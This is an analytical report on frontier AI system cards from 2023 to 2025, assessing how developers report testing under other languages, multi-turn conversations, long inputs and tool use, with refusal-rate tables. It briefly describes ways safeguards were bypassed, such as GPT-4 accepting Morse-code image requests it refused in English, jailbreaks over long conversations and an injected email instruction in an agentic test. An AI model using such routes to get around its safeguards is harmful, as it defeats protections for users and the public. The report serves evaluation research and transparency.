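# Which test conditions frontier AI system cards report, 2023 to 2025, and whether the gaps were missed or deprioritized

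## What a system card is and how to read one for test conditions

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to describe how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it put in place. Most of the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come with one. Some cards are six pages long and others more than 120. For people outside the companies, they are the main evidence of what a developer checked before release. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish "system cards", Google publishes "model cards" and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes", with no standard structure among them. This report calls all of these "system cards".

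How a tester runs a test can decide its result. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Zulu, or refuse it in the first message but answer it in the fiftieth. When someone discovers such a failure after release, there are three broad explanations. The developer may have missed it because it didn't know such failures occur. It may have known about them but deprioritized them, doing little or no testing. Or it may have tested for them and left the result out of the system card. The cards are the natural place to start looking for an answer, but they are easy to misread, largely because developers organize them around risks and mention test conditions in passing.

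### Where the form came from and who writes it

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a one- to two-page record of what the model is for and how well it performs, with results broken down by group and by condition. The proposal was partly a response to a finding by Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. Follow-up work showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, a difference that a single accuracy figure for all users would hide.

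The proposal drew on practices in older industries. Electronics makers publish datasheets that give a component's performance under different test conditions. In crash testing, engineers added dummies modeled on women's bodies only once studies had shown that side impacts seriously injured women's heads more often than men's. Mitchell and colleagues gave these kinds of conditions their own section of the card, called "Factors". One of their sample warnings was that a model was unsuitable for texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so input length already appeared as a condition in 2018.

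Meta popularized the term "system card" with a prototype for Instagram's feed ranking, published in February 2022. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argues that a card about one model cannot describe a product in which several models and other technologies work together. OpenAI used the format for its image generator DALL·E 2 (the card is linked from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*) and then for GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and covers usage policies and abuse monitoring as well as the model itself.

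The original template had a place for conditions but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated place for safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-4 card is nearly the reverse. It has twelve headings for risks, including hallucination, privacy, cybersecurity and economic impact, and only one, "interactions with other systems", comes close to describing a condition of use. To find out which language OpenAI used in a test, or how many messages the test ran over, a reader has to look in the footnotes and test descriptions.

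The company that sells the model writes its system card, runs most of the tests and chooses which results to publish. Outsiders contribute, but on the developer's terms. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to probe GPT-4, chose the areas they would cover and wrote up the findings itself. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes how one internal team tests for dangerous capabilities, a second internal team criticizes its report, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide which safety standard the model requires.

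Developers publish system cards largely because they promised to. In July 2023, several leading developers pledged at the White House to publish reports on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. They made similar promises through the G7 that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), under the White House pledge, the reports should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The wording quoted there doesn't specify test conditions, so the companies choose them.

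### Conditions, risks and kinds of test

A test condition is how a tester runs a test. Four of them matter here.

- Language. A tester asks in English how to build ransomware, then puts the same request in Hausa, a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training and testing.
- Number of turns. In a single-turn test the tester sends one prompt and grades one reply. In a multi-turn test the exchange continues: a user opens with chemistry homework and arrives, thirty messages later, at explosives.
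- Length of input. In a long-context test the tester pastes in 400 pages of contracts, with a harmful instruction on page 350, and checks whether the model still keeps to its rules.
- Tools. In an agentic test the model takes a series of actions with a browser, a terminal or some other tool. The tester might let it sort an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward all the others to a stranger.

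A failure class is a kind of failure that appears under one of these conditions and may not appear under others. A risk domain is the harm the tester is looking for, such as bioweapons, fraud or self-harm. Every test has both a risk domain and a set of conditions, so a card can cover a dozen risk domains thoroughly while testing them all under the same conditions.

Anthropic's May 2025 card is a good one to practice on because it reports more test conditions than most. For its main refusal test, Anthropic sent the models tens of thousands of clearly harmful requests covering bioweapons, child safety, cyber attacks and other domains. The test was single-turn, in "multiple languages", with extended thinking on and off. Claude Opus 4's overall harmless response rate, the share of requests it refused or answered safely, was 98.43%. Anthropic splits this figure by thinking mode (97.92% in standard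 mode, 98.94% in extended mode) but not by language.

An average like this can hide poor results in one language. Suppose one prompt in twenty was in a language in which the model gave harmful answers to a fifth of the requests. With a harmless response rate of 99.4% on all the other prompts, the overall rate would still be 98.43%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published number cannot rule it out, and a reader who sees "multiple languages" next to 98.43% may well assume that it does.

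It also matters whether a test measures what a model can do (a capability test) or whether it behaves safely (a safeguard test), because developers often run the two under different conditions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 refers readers to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for differences in performance between languages, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to the card that it built and tested its safeguards mostly in English. A developer can therefore report high exam scores in 20 languages but refusal rates only in English, and someone skimming for the word "multilingual" would mistakenly count the condition as covered for both kinds of test.

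Tests with tools can be misread in the same way. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, connected the model to a program that let it run code, and checked whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. It could not, which was reassuring about capability but doesn't show whether GPT-4 would refuse a user who asked it to run a phishing attack with the same tools. ARC also never had the final version of the model. Anthropic runs some tests on "helpful-only" versions of its models, from which it has removed the harmlessness training. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it doesn't show what the released model would refuse. It therefore helps to check which version of the model was tested for each number in a card.

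### Five states a failure class can be in

At the moment of release, any failure class is in one of five states. The table gives the evidence that would establish each.

| State at release | Evidence that would show it | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to the developer | Internal records or a credible account by the developer, and no earlier statement of its own naming the weakness | Missed |
| Known and untested | A dated statement from before release naming the weakness, plus an admission that nobody tested for it | Deprioritized |
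| Known and tested thinly | A dated statement, plus a test description showing few prompts, few languages or an outdated version of the model | Deprioritized |
| Tested but unreported | A later document or statement that places a test before release | Unreported |
| Tested and published | A result in the card, with the test condition spelled out | None needed |

Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer did not know something, but a single dated sentence from before release can prove that it did. The main task is therefore to find such sentences. A card's silence is much weaker evidence than it first seems, since a developer may say nothing about long conversations because it never thought of them, ran out of time, or tested them and did not publish the result. OpenAI has been fairly open that it publishes selectively. When it launched a web page of safety scores in May 2025, it called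 them "a subset" of its results, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Later that year, responding to tests that Anthropic had run on models such as o3, OpenAI said that it "had found similar results internally", which indicates an internal test but not its date.

### Late and missing cards

A missing system card is weak evidence that a model went untested, as several releases in early 2025 show. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a card. On April 2 a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that documentation was on its way. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the release. It was six pages long, and Google deferred its findings on dangerous capabilities to separate reports. *Google released safety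 risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a governance expert who called the card "meager". British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). If the spokesperson's account is right, Google had tested the model but reported none of those tests for about three weeks. It is unclear from the account whether any of the tests involved other languages or long conversations.

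OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 and never published a system card for it. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that it "is not a frontier model". Two days after the launch, OpenAI (2025) published a full system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, so it was choosing which models merited one. In May, OpenAI added that GPT-4.1 brought no "new modalities or ways of interacting", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. That reason holds only if safety results carry over from an older model to a newer one that people use in the same way.

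OpenAI published scores for GPT-4.1 on its new web page a month after launch. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) gives 0.99 on the standard refusal test and 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The StrongReject score was lower than those of o3 and GPT-4o mini. Whether OpenAI ran these tests before the April 14 release or only afterwards is not public, so we can't tell whether the weakness was untested or unreported at launch.

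Two other cases are milder. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, its web research agent, weeks after the product came out, and critics said Meta's report on Llama 4 was too short, according to Nolan and Kahn.

### Three dates, and the holes in the record

For each of the four conditions, we can tell the states apart mostly by three dates: when a developer first acknowledged the weakness in writing, when it first mentioned a test for it, and when it first published a safeguard result as a number. A long interval between the acknowledgement and the mention of a test suggests that the developer deprioritized the problem, although it may have tested without saying so. A long interval between the mention of a test and a published number suggests unreported results. Each date is only the latest possible one, since a company that describes a weakness in March may have known of it much earlier.

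Developers revise system cards after publication, so dating their contents takes some care. The copy of the GPT-4 card on OpenAI's servers includes a passage about users generating images with DALL·E 3, which did not exist when GPT-4 launched in March 2023. A sentence in that copy is therefore not necessarily evidence of what OpenAI knew then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index mostly lists the date of each card's latest update. Its entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated June 27, 2025, more than two months after the card's first version.

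Developers also disclose test conditions late, or by reference. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) explains that the company's long-standing refusal test covered several languages and, unlike a newer one, was not "highly multiturn". This information applies to earlier cards as well as to GPT-5. The card also says that OpenAI will soon stop publishing the older test's scores, so their absence from later cards may not mean that OpenAI has stopped running the test. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety approach as largely the same as in two previous cards, so readers have to consult those as well.

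Companies differ in what they publish about their testing. OpenAI published cards for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 between March 2023 and December 2025, and its *Deployment safety* page also lists cards and addenda for its GPT-6 models. Anthropic's cards are long and comparatively explicit about how it ran its tests. Google splits its material between short model cards and a longer technical report for each model family. Meta publishes papers and model cards for its Llama models, while its documents titled "system cards" mostly explain the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The Chinese developer DeepSeek issues technical reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports, none of them from Grok's maker xAI, from 0 to 2 on how fully they described their testing. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model averaged 0.22. The scores cover only the reporting, not the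 quality of the tests. When a developer describes so little of its testing, its not mentioning a particular condition is almost worthless as evidence.

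## What the cards say about languages other than English

In footnote 27 of the GPT-4 card, published in March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that it had developed and tested most of its safeguards and measurements "primarily in English" and from an American perspective. Most of the model's training text and alignment data was also in English. OpenAI had "some evidence" that safeguards built in English carry over to other languages, but said it had not tested this robustly. It therefore expected mistakes, such as a safeguard mistaking harmless text from another culture for hate speech.

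OpenAI therefore did not miss this type of failure in GPT-4. It remains unclear how much OpenAI and other developers later tested for it, and how much of that testing they published. The cards from the next two years cover models' performance in other languages extensively but include very little about whether models refuse harmful requests in those languages.

### How English got into GPT-4's safeguards

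OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse requests in several steps, each of which could have relied on English. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts and ranked the model's own outputs from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as a reward when fine-tuning GPT-4. For refusals, OpenAI added another grader, a copy of GPT-4 that compared each reply with a written rubric and classified it as a proper refusal, an evasive one or a harmful answer. The sample rubrics in the card are in English, and one defines a proper refusal as an apology starting with "I", such as "I'm sorry", and rules out any reply containing the word "we". GPT-4 could presumably apply such a rubric to a reply in Hausa, but the card gives no figures on how accurately it did so.

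Models that learn from many languages tend to represent the same request similarly across languages, so a model that learns to refuse in English may well refuse in French too. This carry-over is probably weakest in languages in which the model has read little text. OpenAI did not say in the footnote what its evidence was or which languages it came from.

The footnote affects how to read the card's headline safety results. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard test, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not break down either figure by language, so it is safest to read both as results for English.

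The outside experts who probed the model by hand had a similar slant. OpenAI noted that they typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that its choice of testers probably influenced how they worked. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester, according to the Financial Times (2023). Another tester, Roya Pakzad, tried the model in Farsi and found a higher proportion of made-up names, numbers and events than in English.

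Pakzad's finding is one person's observation, without published counts, but it is the kind of thing OpenAI had recruited testers to find. The card's section on hallucinations reports that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 19 percentage points on one internal test and 29 on another, and does not mention language. The rest of the card includes only a general remark that performance is worse for speakers of some languages. If Pakzad passed the observation on before release, this is a small example of a developer leaving out a result it had.

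OpenAI published one finding from testing in several languages. Its testers got GPT-4 to write text favorable to autocratic governments in more than one language, and OpenAI said it would take more testing to establish whether the choice of language affects the model's answers. The card directly compares refusals in English with refusals in anything else only once, and that comparison is with Morse code. A passage that OpenAI added after launch describes GPT-4 accepting image requests written in Morse code that it refused when they were written in English. Shane Jones, an engineer outside OpenAI, was the first to point this out publicly. Morse code is not really a language, but the case shows that a refusal in English did not guarantee a refusal when the same request came in another form.

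In the card's conclusion, OpenAI encouraged developers to test their safeguards on datasets in multiple languages. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before launch, and by its own account spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. By the definitions given earlier, language was a deprioritized failure class for GPT-4, because OpenAI named the weakness in the card and had done little testing for it. OpenAI was not necessarily careless, since it had some reason to expect its safety mitigations to carry over to other languages, and it disclosed the gap, although in a footnote about twenty pages into the card.

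### What models can do, language by language

OpenAI (2023) published the card as part of its GPT-4 technical report, which covers capability in other languages in much more detail. OpenAI machine-translated MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, into 26 languages and charted GPT-4's score in each. In most of them, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 did in English. A similar chart for refusals would have needed a set of harmful prompts, the same translation software and a way to grade the replies. OpenAI already had the prompts and was already using GPT-4 to grade replies in English.

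Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the card for the models it released that March, has a section on languages that covers only capability. Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the three models, solved 90.7% of a translated set of grade-school math problems and scored above 90% in eight languages, including Bengali and Thai. On a multilingual version of MMLU, it scored 79.1%, up from 63.4% for Claude 2.1. Anthropic charted the results of both tests by language.

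Anthropic said it ran these tests because it was expanding around the world, with its chatbot available in 95 countries and its programming interface in 159. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to testing refusals, since people in those countries could also ask for harmful things in their own languages. Anthropic warned twice that the models perform less well in low-resource languages. Both warnings are about the quality of the models' work, so they count only loosely as an acknowledgement that safeguards might be weaker in those languages.

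OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports the most detailed capability results. OpenAI and outside researchers tested the model in five African languages on translated grade-school science questions and on translated questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Language | Science, GPT-4 | Science, GPT-4o | TruthfulQA, GPT-4 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4o |
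|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.7 | 94.8 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Swahili | 83.5 | 86.5 | 62.0 | 64.4 |
| Hausa | 28.8 | 75.4 | 37.6 | 59.2 |
| Amharic | 27.4 | 71.4 | 42.6 | 55.4 |
| Northern Sotho | 30.0 | 70.0 | 42.9 | 59.1 |
| Yoruba | 31.7 | 65.8 | 41.3 | 51.1 |

(The card's text attributes a jump from 6.1% with GPT-3.5 to 71.4% with GPT-4o to Hausa, but its table gives those figures for Amharic. The text's own figures for the gap between English and Hausa match the table, so the table is probably right.)

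The science questions are multiple choice, mostly with four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of them right. GPT-4 did little better than that in four of the five African languages. Even in 2023, I think GPT-4's limited usefulness in Hausa was a weak reason to disregard poor safeguards in that language, since a model can fail exams and still produce harmful text. That reason doesn't apply to GPT-4o, which answered three quarters of the Hausa questions correctly. As a model improves in a language, a harmful answer in that language becomes more useful to the person asking, so an untested safeguard becomes a bigger problem.

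Translated questions may also overstate a model's ability in a language. The same researchers worked with fluent speakers to write new reading questions in three of the languages. On the Amharic questions, GPT-4o scored 44.2%, only 2.6 points above GPT-4's 41.6%, compared with a 44-point lead on the translated science questions. The comparison is rough because the Amharic set has only 77 questions and tests a different skill. Developers often build multilingual safety tests by translating English prompts, which may also differ from what a native speaker would type.

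### Refusals and other safeguards in 2024

Claude 3's refusal results came mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Anthropic mentioned that users in the collection sometimes switch languages, so the test probably included some text that was not English. Claude 3 Opus refused 92.0% of the toxic prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic added to the card in June 2024, refused 96.4%. Anthropic did not break down either figure by language. It also had testers discuss harmful topics with the models using images and text. It judged 370 of Claude 3 Opus's 378 responses harmless but did not say which languages the testers used.

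Anthropic used human raters to evaluate its models in several languages and to evaluate harmlessness, but it did not report harmlessness by language. For Claude 3, it collected raters' preferences in eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and separately had crowdworkers try to get the models to say something toxic or harmful. In the June 2024 update, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus 55% of the time in the "multilingual" category and 52% of the time in the "harmlessness" category. Neither figure shows how the models compare on harmlessness in a particular language, such as Hindi.

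Anthropic tested for bias with a benchmark designed for a US English-speaking context. One sample question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest bias score of the models compared when the questions left out key context. This result is encouraging for American users, but it is little evidence about other kinds of bias, such as caste prejudice in Hindi.

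GPT-4o's card has more on language. OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them, a big change from GPT-4's mostly Western testers. However, OpenAI did not publish how many of those languages the testers used in testing, or how many prompts they tried in each. It listed "multilingual observations" among the areas they covered, and the card includes one such observation, that the model sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent.

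OpenAI published GPT-4o's refusal results without breaking them down by language. An appendix gives separate scores for categories such as extremist propaganda and instructions for self-harm, for text and audio, and for GPT-4o and the model already in use. On the overall measure of avoiding unsafe output, GPT-4o scored 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio.

For text, OpenAI relied on its earlier work. It wrote that it had found no incremental risks in text and images beyond those in the cards for GPT-4 and its image-reading version, and it referred readers to the GPT-4 card for its handling of disallowed text. For text refusals in other languages, the 2024 card therefore relies on safeguards that OpenAI had said in 2023, in footnote 27 of the GPT-4 card, were not robustly tested outside English. Yet the 2024 card's introduction claims significant improvement in non-English text.

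Two of the voice tests come close to reporting results by language. In one, OpenAI checked whether the model's refusals changed with the speaker's voice, using 27 voice samples from speakers from a wide range of countries, and found no variation. All the samples were in English, so the test covered accent but not language. In the other, OpenAI tested a safeguard, a classifier that cuts off the conversation if the model starts speaking in an unapproved voice, such as an imitation of the user's, and reported results for English and for all other languages combined. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in both groups. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in the other languages.

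That result reports a safeguard's performance separately for English and other languages, but it covers only voice imitation, and a single figure for all non-English languages could hide large differences among them. OpenAI also acknowledged that its moderation might refuse too often and disconnect more conversations than necessary when they were not in English. It had predicted this kind of mistake in footnote 27, seventeen months earlier.

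TruthfulQA can count as a test of either capability or safeguards. In GPT-4's card, OpenAI used it as evidence that its measures against hallucination worked. If it counts as a safeguard test, the TruthfulQA scores in five African languages are the closest thing in GPT-4o's card to a safeguard result by language. GPT-4o scored much lower in Yoruba (51.1%) than in English (81.4%). This is consistent with what Pakzad had noticed in Farsi, although TruthfulQA measures something narrower than invented names and numbers.

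### One rate for "multiple languages"

By May 2025 Anthropic was also running its main refusal test in languages other than English, as in the single-turn test of Claude Opus 4 described earlier. Anthropic ran a second test of similar size with harmless prompts on sensitive topics, such as how to store ammunition at home, to measure how often the models refused without good reason. The table gives the results of both tests in percent.

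| Model | Harmless response rate, overall | Standard thinking | Extended thinking | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.43 | 97.92 | 98.94 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | 98.76 | 98.39 | 99.13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.99 | 98.59 | 99.40 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.96 | 98.27 | 99.65 | 0.45 |

(ASL-3 safeguards are extra protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, aimed mainly at biological weapons.)

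The overall rate of 98.43% could include a much lower rate in one language, depending on the mix of languages. Suppose, again hypothetically, that Anthropic had used ten languages with equal numbers of prompts, and that Claude Opus 4 responded safely to every prompt in nine of them. The rate in the tenth language would then be 84.3%, since (9 × 100 + 84.3) / 10 = 98.43. In that language, the model would give a harmful answer to nearly one in six clearly harmful requests.

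If harmful answers make up a share *h* of all replies, and one language makes up a share *w* of the prompts, then the harmless response rate in that language is at least 1 − *h*/*w*. For Claude Opus 4, *h* is 1.57%, so the lowest possible rate in any language is about 92% with five equally weighted languages and about 69% with twenty. Readers can't calculate this limit for the actual test because Anthropic's description of it includes neither the number of languages nor the share of prompts in each.

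The same arithmetic gives less cause for concern about the second test, in which Claude Opus 4 refused only 0.07% of harmless prompts. If the prompts were split evenly among ten languages and every refusal was in one of them, the rate in that language would still be 0.7%. This makes a serious over-refusal problem in any language very unlikely, at least on prompts like these, unless that language made up only a tiny share of the prompts. An average closer to perfect leaves less room for a bad result in one language, and the rate for harmful prompts was not close enough to rule one out.

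There is also some evidence against the hypothetical case. Anthropic wrote that the remaining harmful responses generally came from requests whose harmful intent was subtle, and that Claude Opus 4's slightly lower score was partly due to its greater ability in biology. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked all the harmful responses to those prompts, which were about a fifth of the harmful responses overall. If the failures had clustered in one language, one might expect Anthropic to have noticed and mentioned it. I suspect the real differences between languages were much smaller than in the example, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

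Anthropic did not report Claude Opus 4's results by language, though a table would probably have taken very little work. It had already run the prompts in each language and graded the replies automatically, so it only needed to sort the results, as it did by thinking mode. OpenAI, by contrast, had done little testing of GPT-4 outside English. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic looked at the results by language and chose not to publish them, or never sorted them that way.

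OpenAI similarly disclosed in its GPT-5 card in August 2025 that its long-standing refusal test covered several languages. It had either added languages since footnote 27 or used a few all along, which the word "primarily" in the footnote allows. Either way, some of the refusal scores that readers of earlier cards might have taken for English were averages over several languages.

### Breakdowns by language, and the three dates

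Meta showed that a breakdown by language was feasible. In the model card for Llama 2, released in July 2023, it stated that testing so far had been in English. A year later, in its paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta charted how often the largest model broke its safety rules and how often it wrongly refused in each of eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta also reported that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, so it had to collect safety data for each one. This is close to the opposite of what OpenAI had hoped in footnote 27, although the companies were describing different models and OpenAI had claimed only "some evidence".

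Eight languages are still few, and Meta's seven besides English all have more text available than Hausa or Yoruba, where carry-over is likely to be weakest. Government institutes have since run joint tests in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. In September 2025, DeepSeek published safety results covering 50 languages with its *Nature* paper on R1, eight months after it released the model. The publication date doesn't show whether DeepSeek had run those tests by the January release.

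The table gives the three dates for the companies whose statements are clear enough to compare. As before, each is only the latest possible date.

| Developer | Acknowledged a weakness in other languages | Mentioned a refusal test that covered them | Published refusal or violation rates by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | August 2025 | Not in the GPT-4 or GPT-4o cards |
| Meta | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2024 |
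| Anthropic | March 2024, for performance only | May 2025 | Not in Claude 4's tables of refusal rates |

OpenAI's footnote came 29 months before its statement that the refusal test was multilingual. Counting hand-testing would shorten that gap by a year or more, since outside testers tried GPT-4 in a few languages before March 2023 and GPT-4o's testers spoke 45 languages in 2024. But hand-testing, unlike the refusal test, doesn't produce a rate that readers can compare between languages or models. Meta published a result for each language about twelve months after its acknowledgement.

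## What the cards say about long conversations and long inputs

In 2023, OpenAI reported how often GPT-4 refused harmful requests in sets of test prompts. In the examples it printed, a user asks a question, such as how to make a bomb, and the model answers once. People also ask follow-up questions, rephrase requests the model has refused, and return to the same conversation for days. A refusal rate for first messages doesn't measure how the model responds later in a conversation.

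Long conversations and long inputs are separate test conditions, but they overlap. As Anthropic explained in the Claude 3 card, the model predicts each new word from all the text in the conversation so far, including its own, so a long enough conversation is also a long input.

### GPT-4o's testers and GPT-4o's scores

Between early March and late June 2024, OpenAI had outside testers probe GPT-4o in four phases.

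| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Single-turn |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures | Single-turn and multi-turn |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates | Multi-turn |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app's voice mode | Multi-turn, in real time |

By the summer of 2024, OpenAI was having most of its outside testers hold multi-turn conversations with GPT-4o, mainly to prepare for the voice mode. The text version had been available to ChatGPT users since May, so some of this testing came after its release.

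Testers found that the model's safeguards seemed to hold up less well when someone interrupted it while it was speaking, deliberately or by accident. Only a live conversation would reveal this problem. OpenAI called the evidence anecdotal and did not publish how often it happened.

The refusal scores came from OpenAI's existing text safety tests. OpenAI converted the prompts to speech and graded transcripts of the model's replies. In the main part of the card, GPT-4o avoided unsafe output 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. OpenAI did not give the number of turns for these tests or for the higher scores in the card's appendix. It later said that the long-standing refusal test was not "highly multiturn", which suggests that the scores mostly reflect short exchanges. OpenAI also used a set of "conversations" to check whether refusals changed with the speaker's voice, but did not report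 their length.

OpenAI was able to use multi-turn conversations to test the model's capabilities. In a study of political persuasion with more than 3,800 participants, some people held a spoken conversation with the model and others talked to a human. Conversations with the model shifted opinions 65% as much as those with a human, and a week later the model's effect had shrunk to 0.8%. The card has no equivalent multi-turn result for refusals.

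The GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, shows early concern about long-term use. During testing, some users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, for example by telling it "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these cases benign but wrote that it needed to investigate how such effects might develop over longer periods, and that it intended to study emotional reliance further. OpenAI had noticed a possible type of failure that depends on how long a user's relationship with the model lasts, and it released the voice mode before doing that further study.

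### Anthropic's multi-turn tests before September 2025

The 370 harmless responses out of 378 mentioned earlier for Claude 3 Opus come from multi-turn conversations. Anthropic's Trust and Safety team talked to the models about topics such as weapons, fraud and child safety, using images as well as text. For each pair of image and conversation, the team judged separately whether the model responded harmlessly and whether it understood the image and gave a useful answer. Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model, gave 375 harmless responses out of 378, but chance could easily produce a difference of five.

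This multi-turn safeguard rate is from March 2024, well before most of the others, but it is hard to use. Anthropic didn't give the number of turns, and it reported the results as a share of "prompts", so the unit is a little unclear. It described two weaknesses. The models sometimes misidentified what was in an image, and they sometimes failed to acknowledge that an image was harmful when the text beside it looked innocent. Neither weakness shows much about whether refusals weaken as a conversation goes on.

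Anthropic said the exercise would also establish a baseline for evaluating models over time. Three months later, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gave refusal rates on two standard datasets but no new figure for this test. The closest result in it is the harmlessness comparison mentioned earlier. Human raters made that comparison turn by turn in conversation, but it does not include how often either model failed.

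Anthropic did much more testing for Claude 4, in May 2025, but the card no longer gave the figure. Anthropic ran thousands of multi-turn conversations with a range of personas, tones and situations, some generated automatically and some conducted by its policy experts. It filtered them with grading rubrics, and people reviewed the ones that might have broken its rules. It concluded that the new models behaved much like Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that extended thinking helped them make safer decisions, particularly about cybersecurity and self-harm. It also wrote that long conversations, and conversations presented as research or education, sometimes led to responses that were "not clearly harmless".

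That last sentence is a dated record that Anthropic knew about the weakness. Anthropic also had much of what it needed to calculate a rate, since it had already sorted the conversations using rubrics. It may have thought that a rate would mislead, because experts were steering some of the conversations toward harmful responses and the result would depend on how hard they pushed. That worry is reasonable, but without a rate, readers had only a single-turn harmless response rate of 98.99% for Claude Sonnet 4 and the word "sometimes" for long conversations.

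### The first rate with a number of turns

Four months later, in September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gave a number for what had been described only as "sometimes." It reports results from a new multi-turn test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4. It seems to be the first Anthropic card to include both a multi-turn failure rate and a number of turns.

Anthropic's staff write each test case, which usually includes a fixed first message. A model with guidance on tactics then plays the user and writes the later messages in response to Claude's replies. Each conversation runs for up to 15 turns, and a grader marks it as a pass or a fail against a rubric written for that test case. Anthropic runs each case ten times because the same opening can lead to quite different conversations.

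The cases cover eight areas, including biological weapons, self-harm and violent extremism, and they are more specific than the categories in a typical usage policy. The set on romance scams, for example, covers the stages from choosing a victim to building a persona and automating the conversation. A scammer might ask for help with each stage separately, and some of the requests would look harmless on their own.

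On this test, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 20–40% of conversations in several risk areas, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed fewer than 5% in the large majority of areas. Anthropic called the test an "initial trial" and noted that the grading did not distinguish mild failures from severe ones.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May, it said the model performed similarly to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in multi-turn testing. That can be true even with the 20–40% failure rate in the September test, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 might have failed just as often. We don't know whether Anthropic had seen rates that high before the May release, because it built the September test afterwards and aimed it at harder cases. For Claude Sonnet 4, long conversations therefore fall between two of the states described earlier, because Anthropic tested them and published its conclusion in words, but only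 later measured the failure rate, or at least published it.

Claude Opus 4.1 is a similar case. Its August *System Card Addendum* (Anthropic, 2025) lists sections on single-turn tests, child safety and bias, but none on multi-turn testing. In November, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 used Claude Opus 4.1 as the comparison and gave these failure rates.

| Risk area | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
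|---|---|---|
| Deadly weapons | 22% (±8%) | 5% (±4%) |
| Violent extremism | 13% (±7%) | 0% |
| Tracking and surveillance | 3% (±3%) | 4% (±4%) |

By then the test had 93 cases in ten risk areas, and each case was still run ten times, with conversations of up to 15 turns. That makes 930 conversations per model, or about 93 per area. The margins of error are roughly what you would get by treating those 93 conversations as independent. Because ten conversations share each test case, they aren't fully independent, and the margins understate the uncertainty about how a model would do on new scenarios. A failure rate of 0% in about 93 conversations is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Anthropic warned against comparing risk areas, since each case has its own rubric and some are harder than others.

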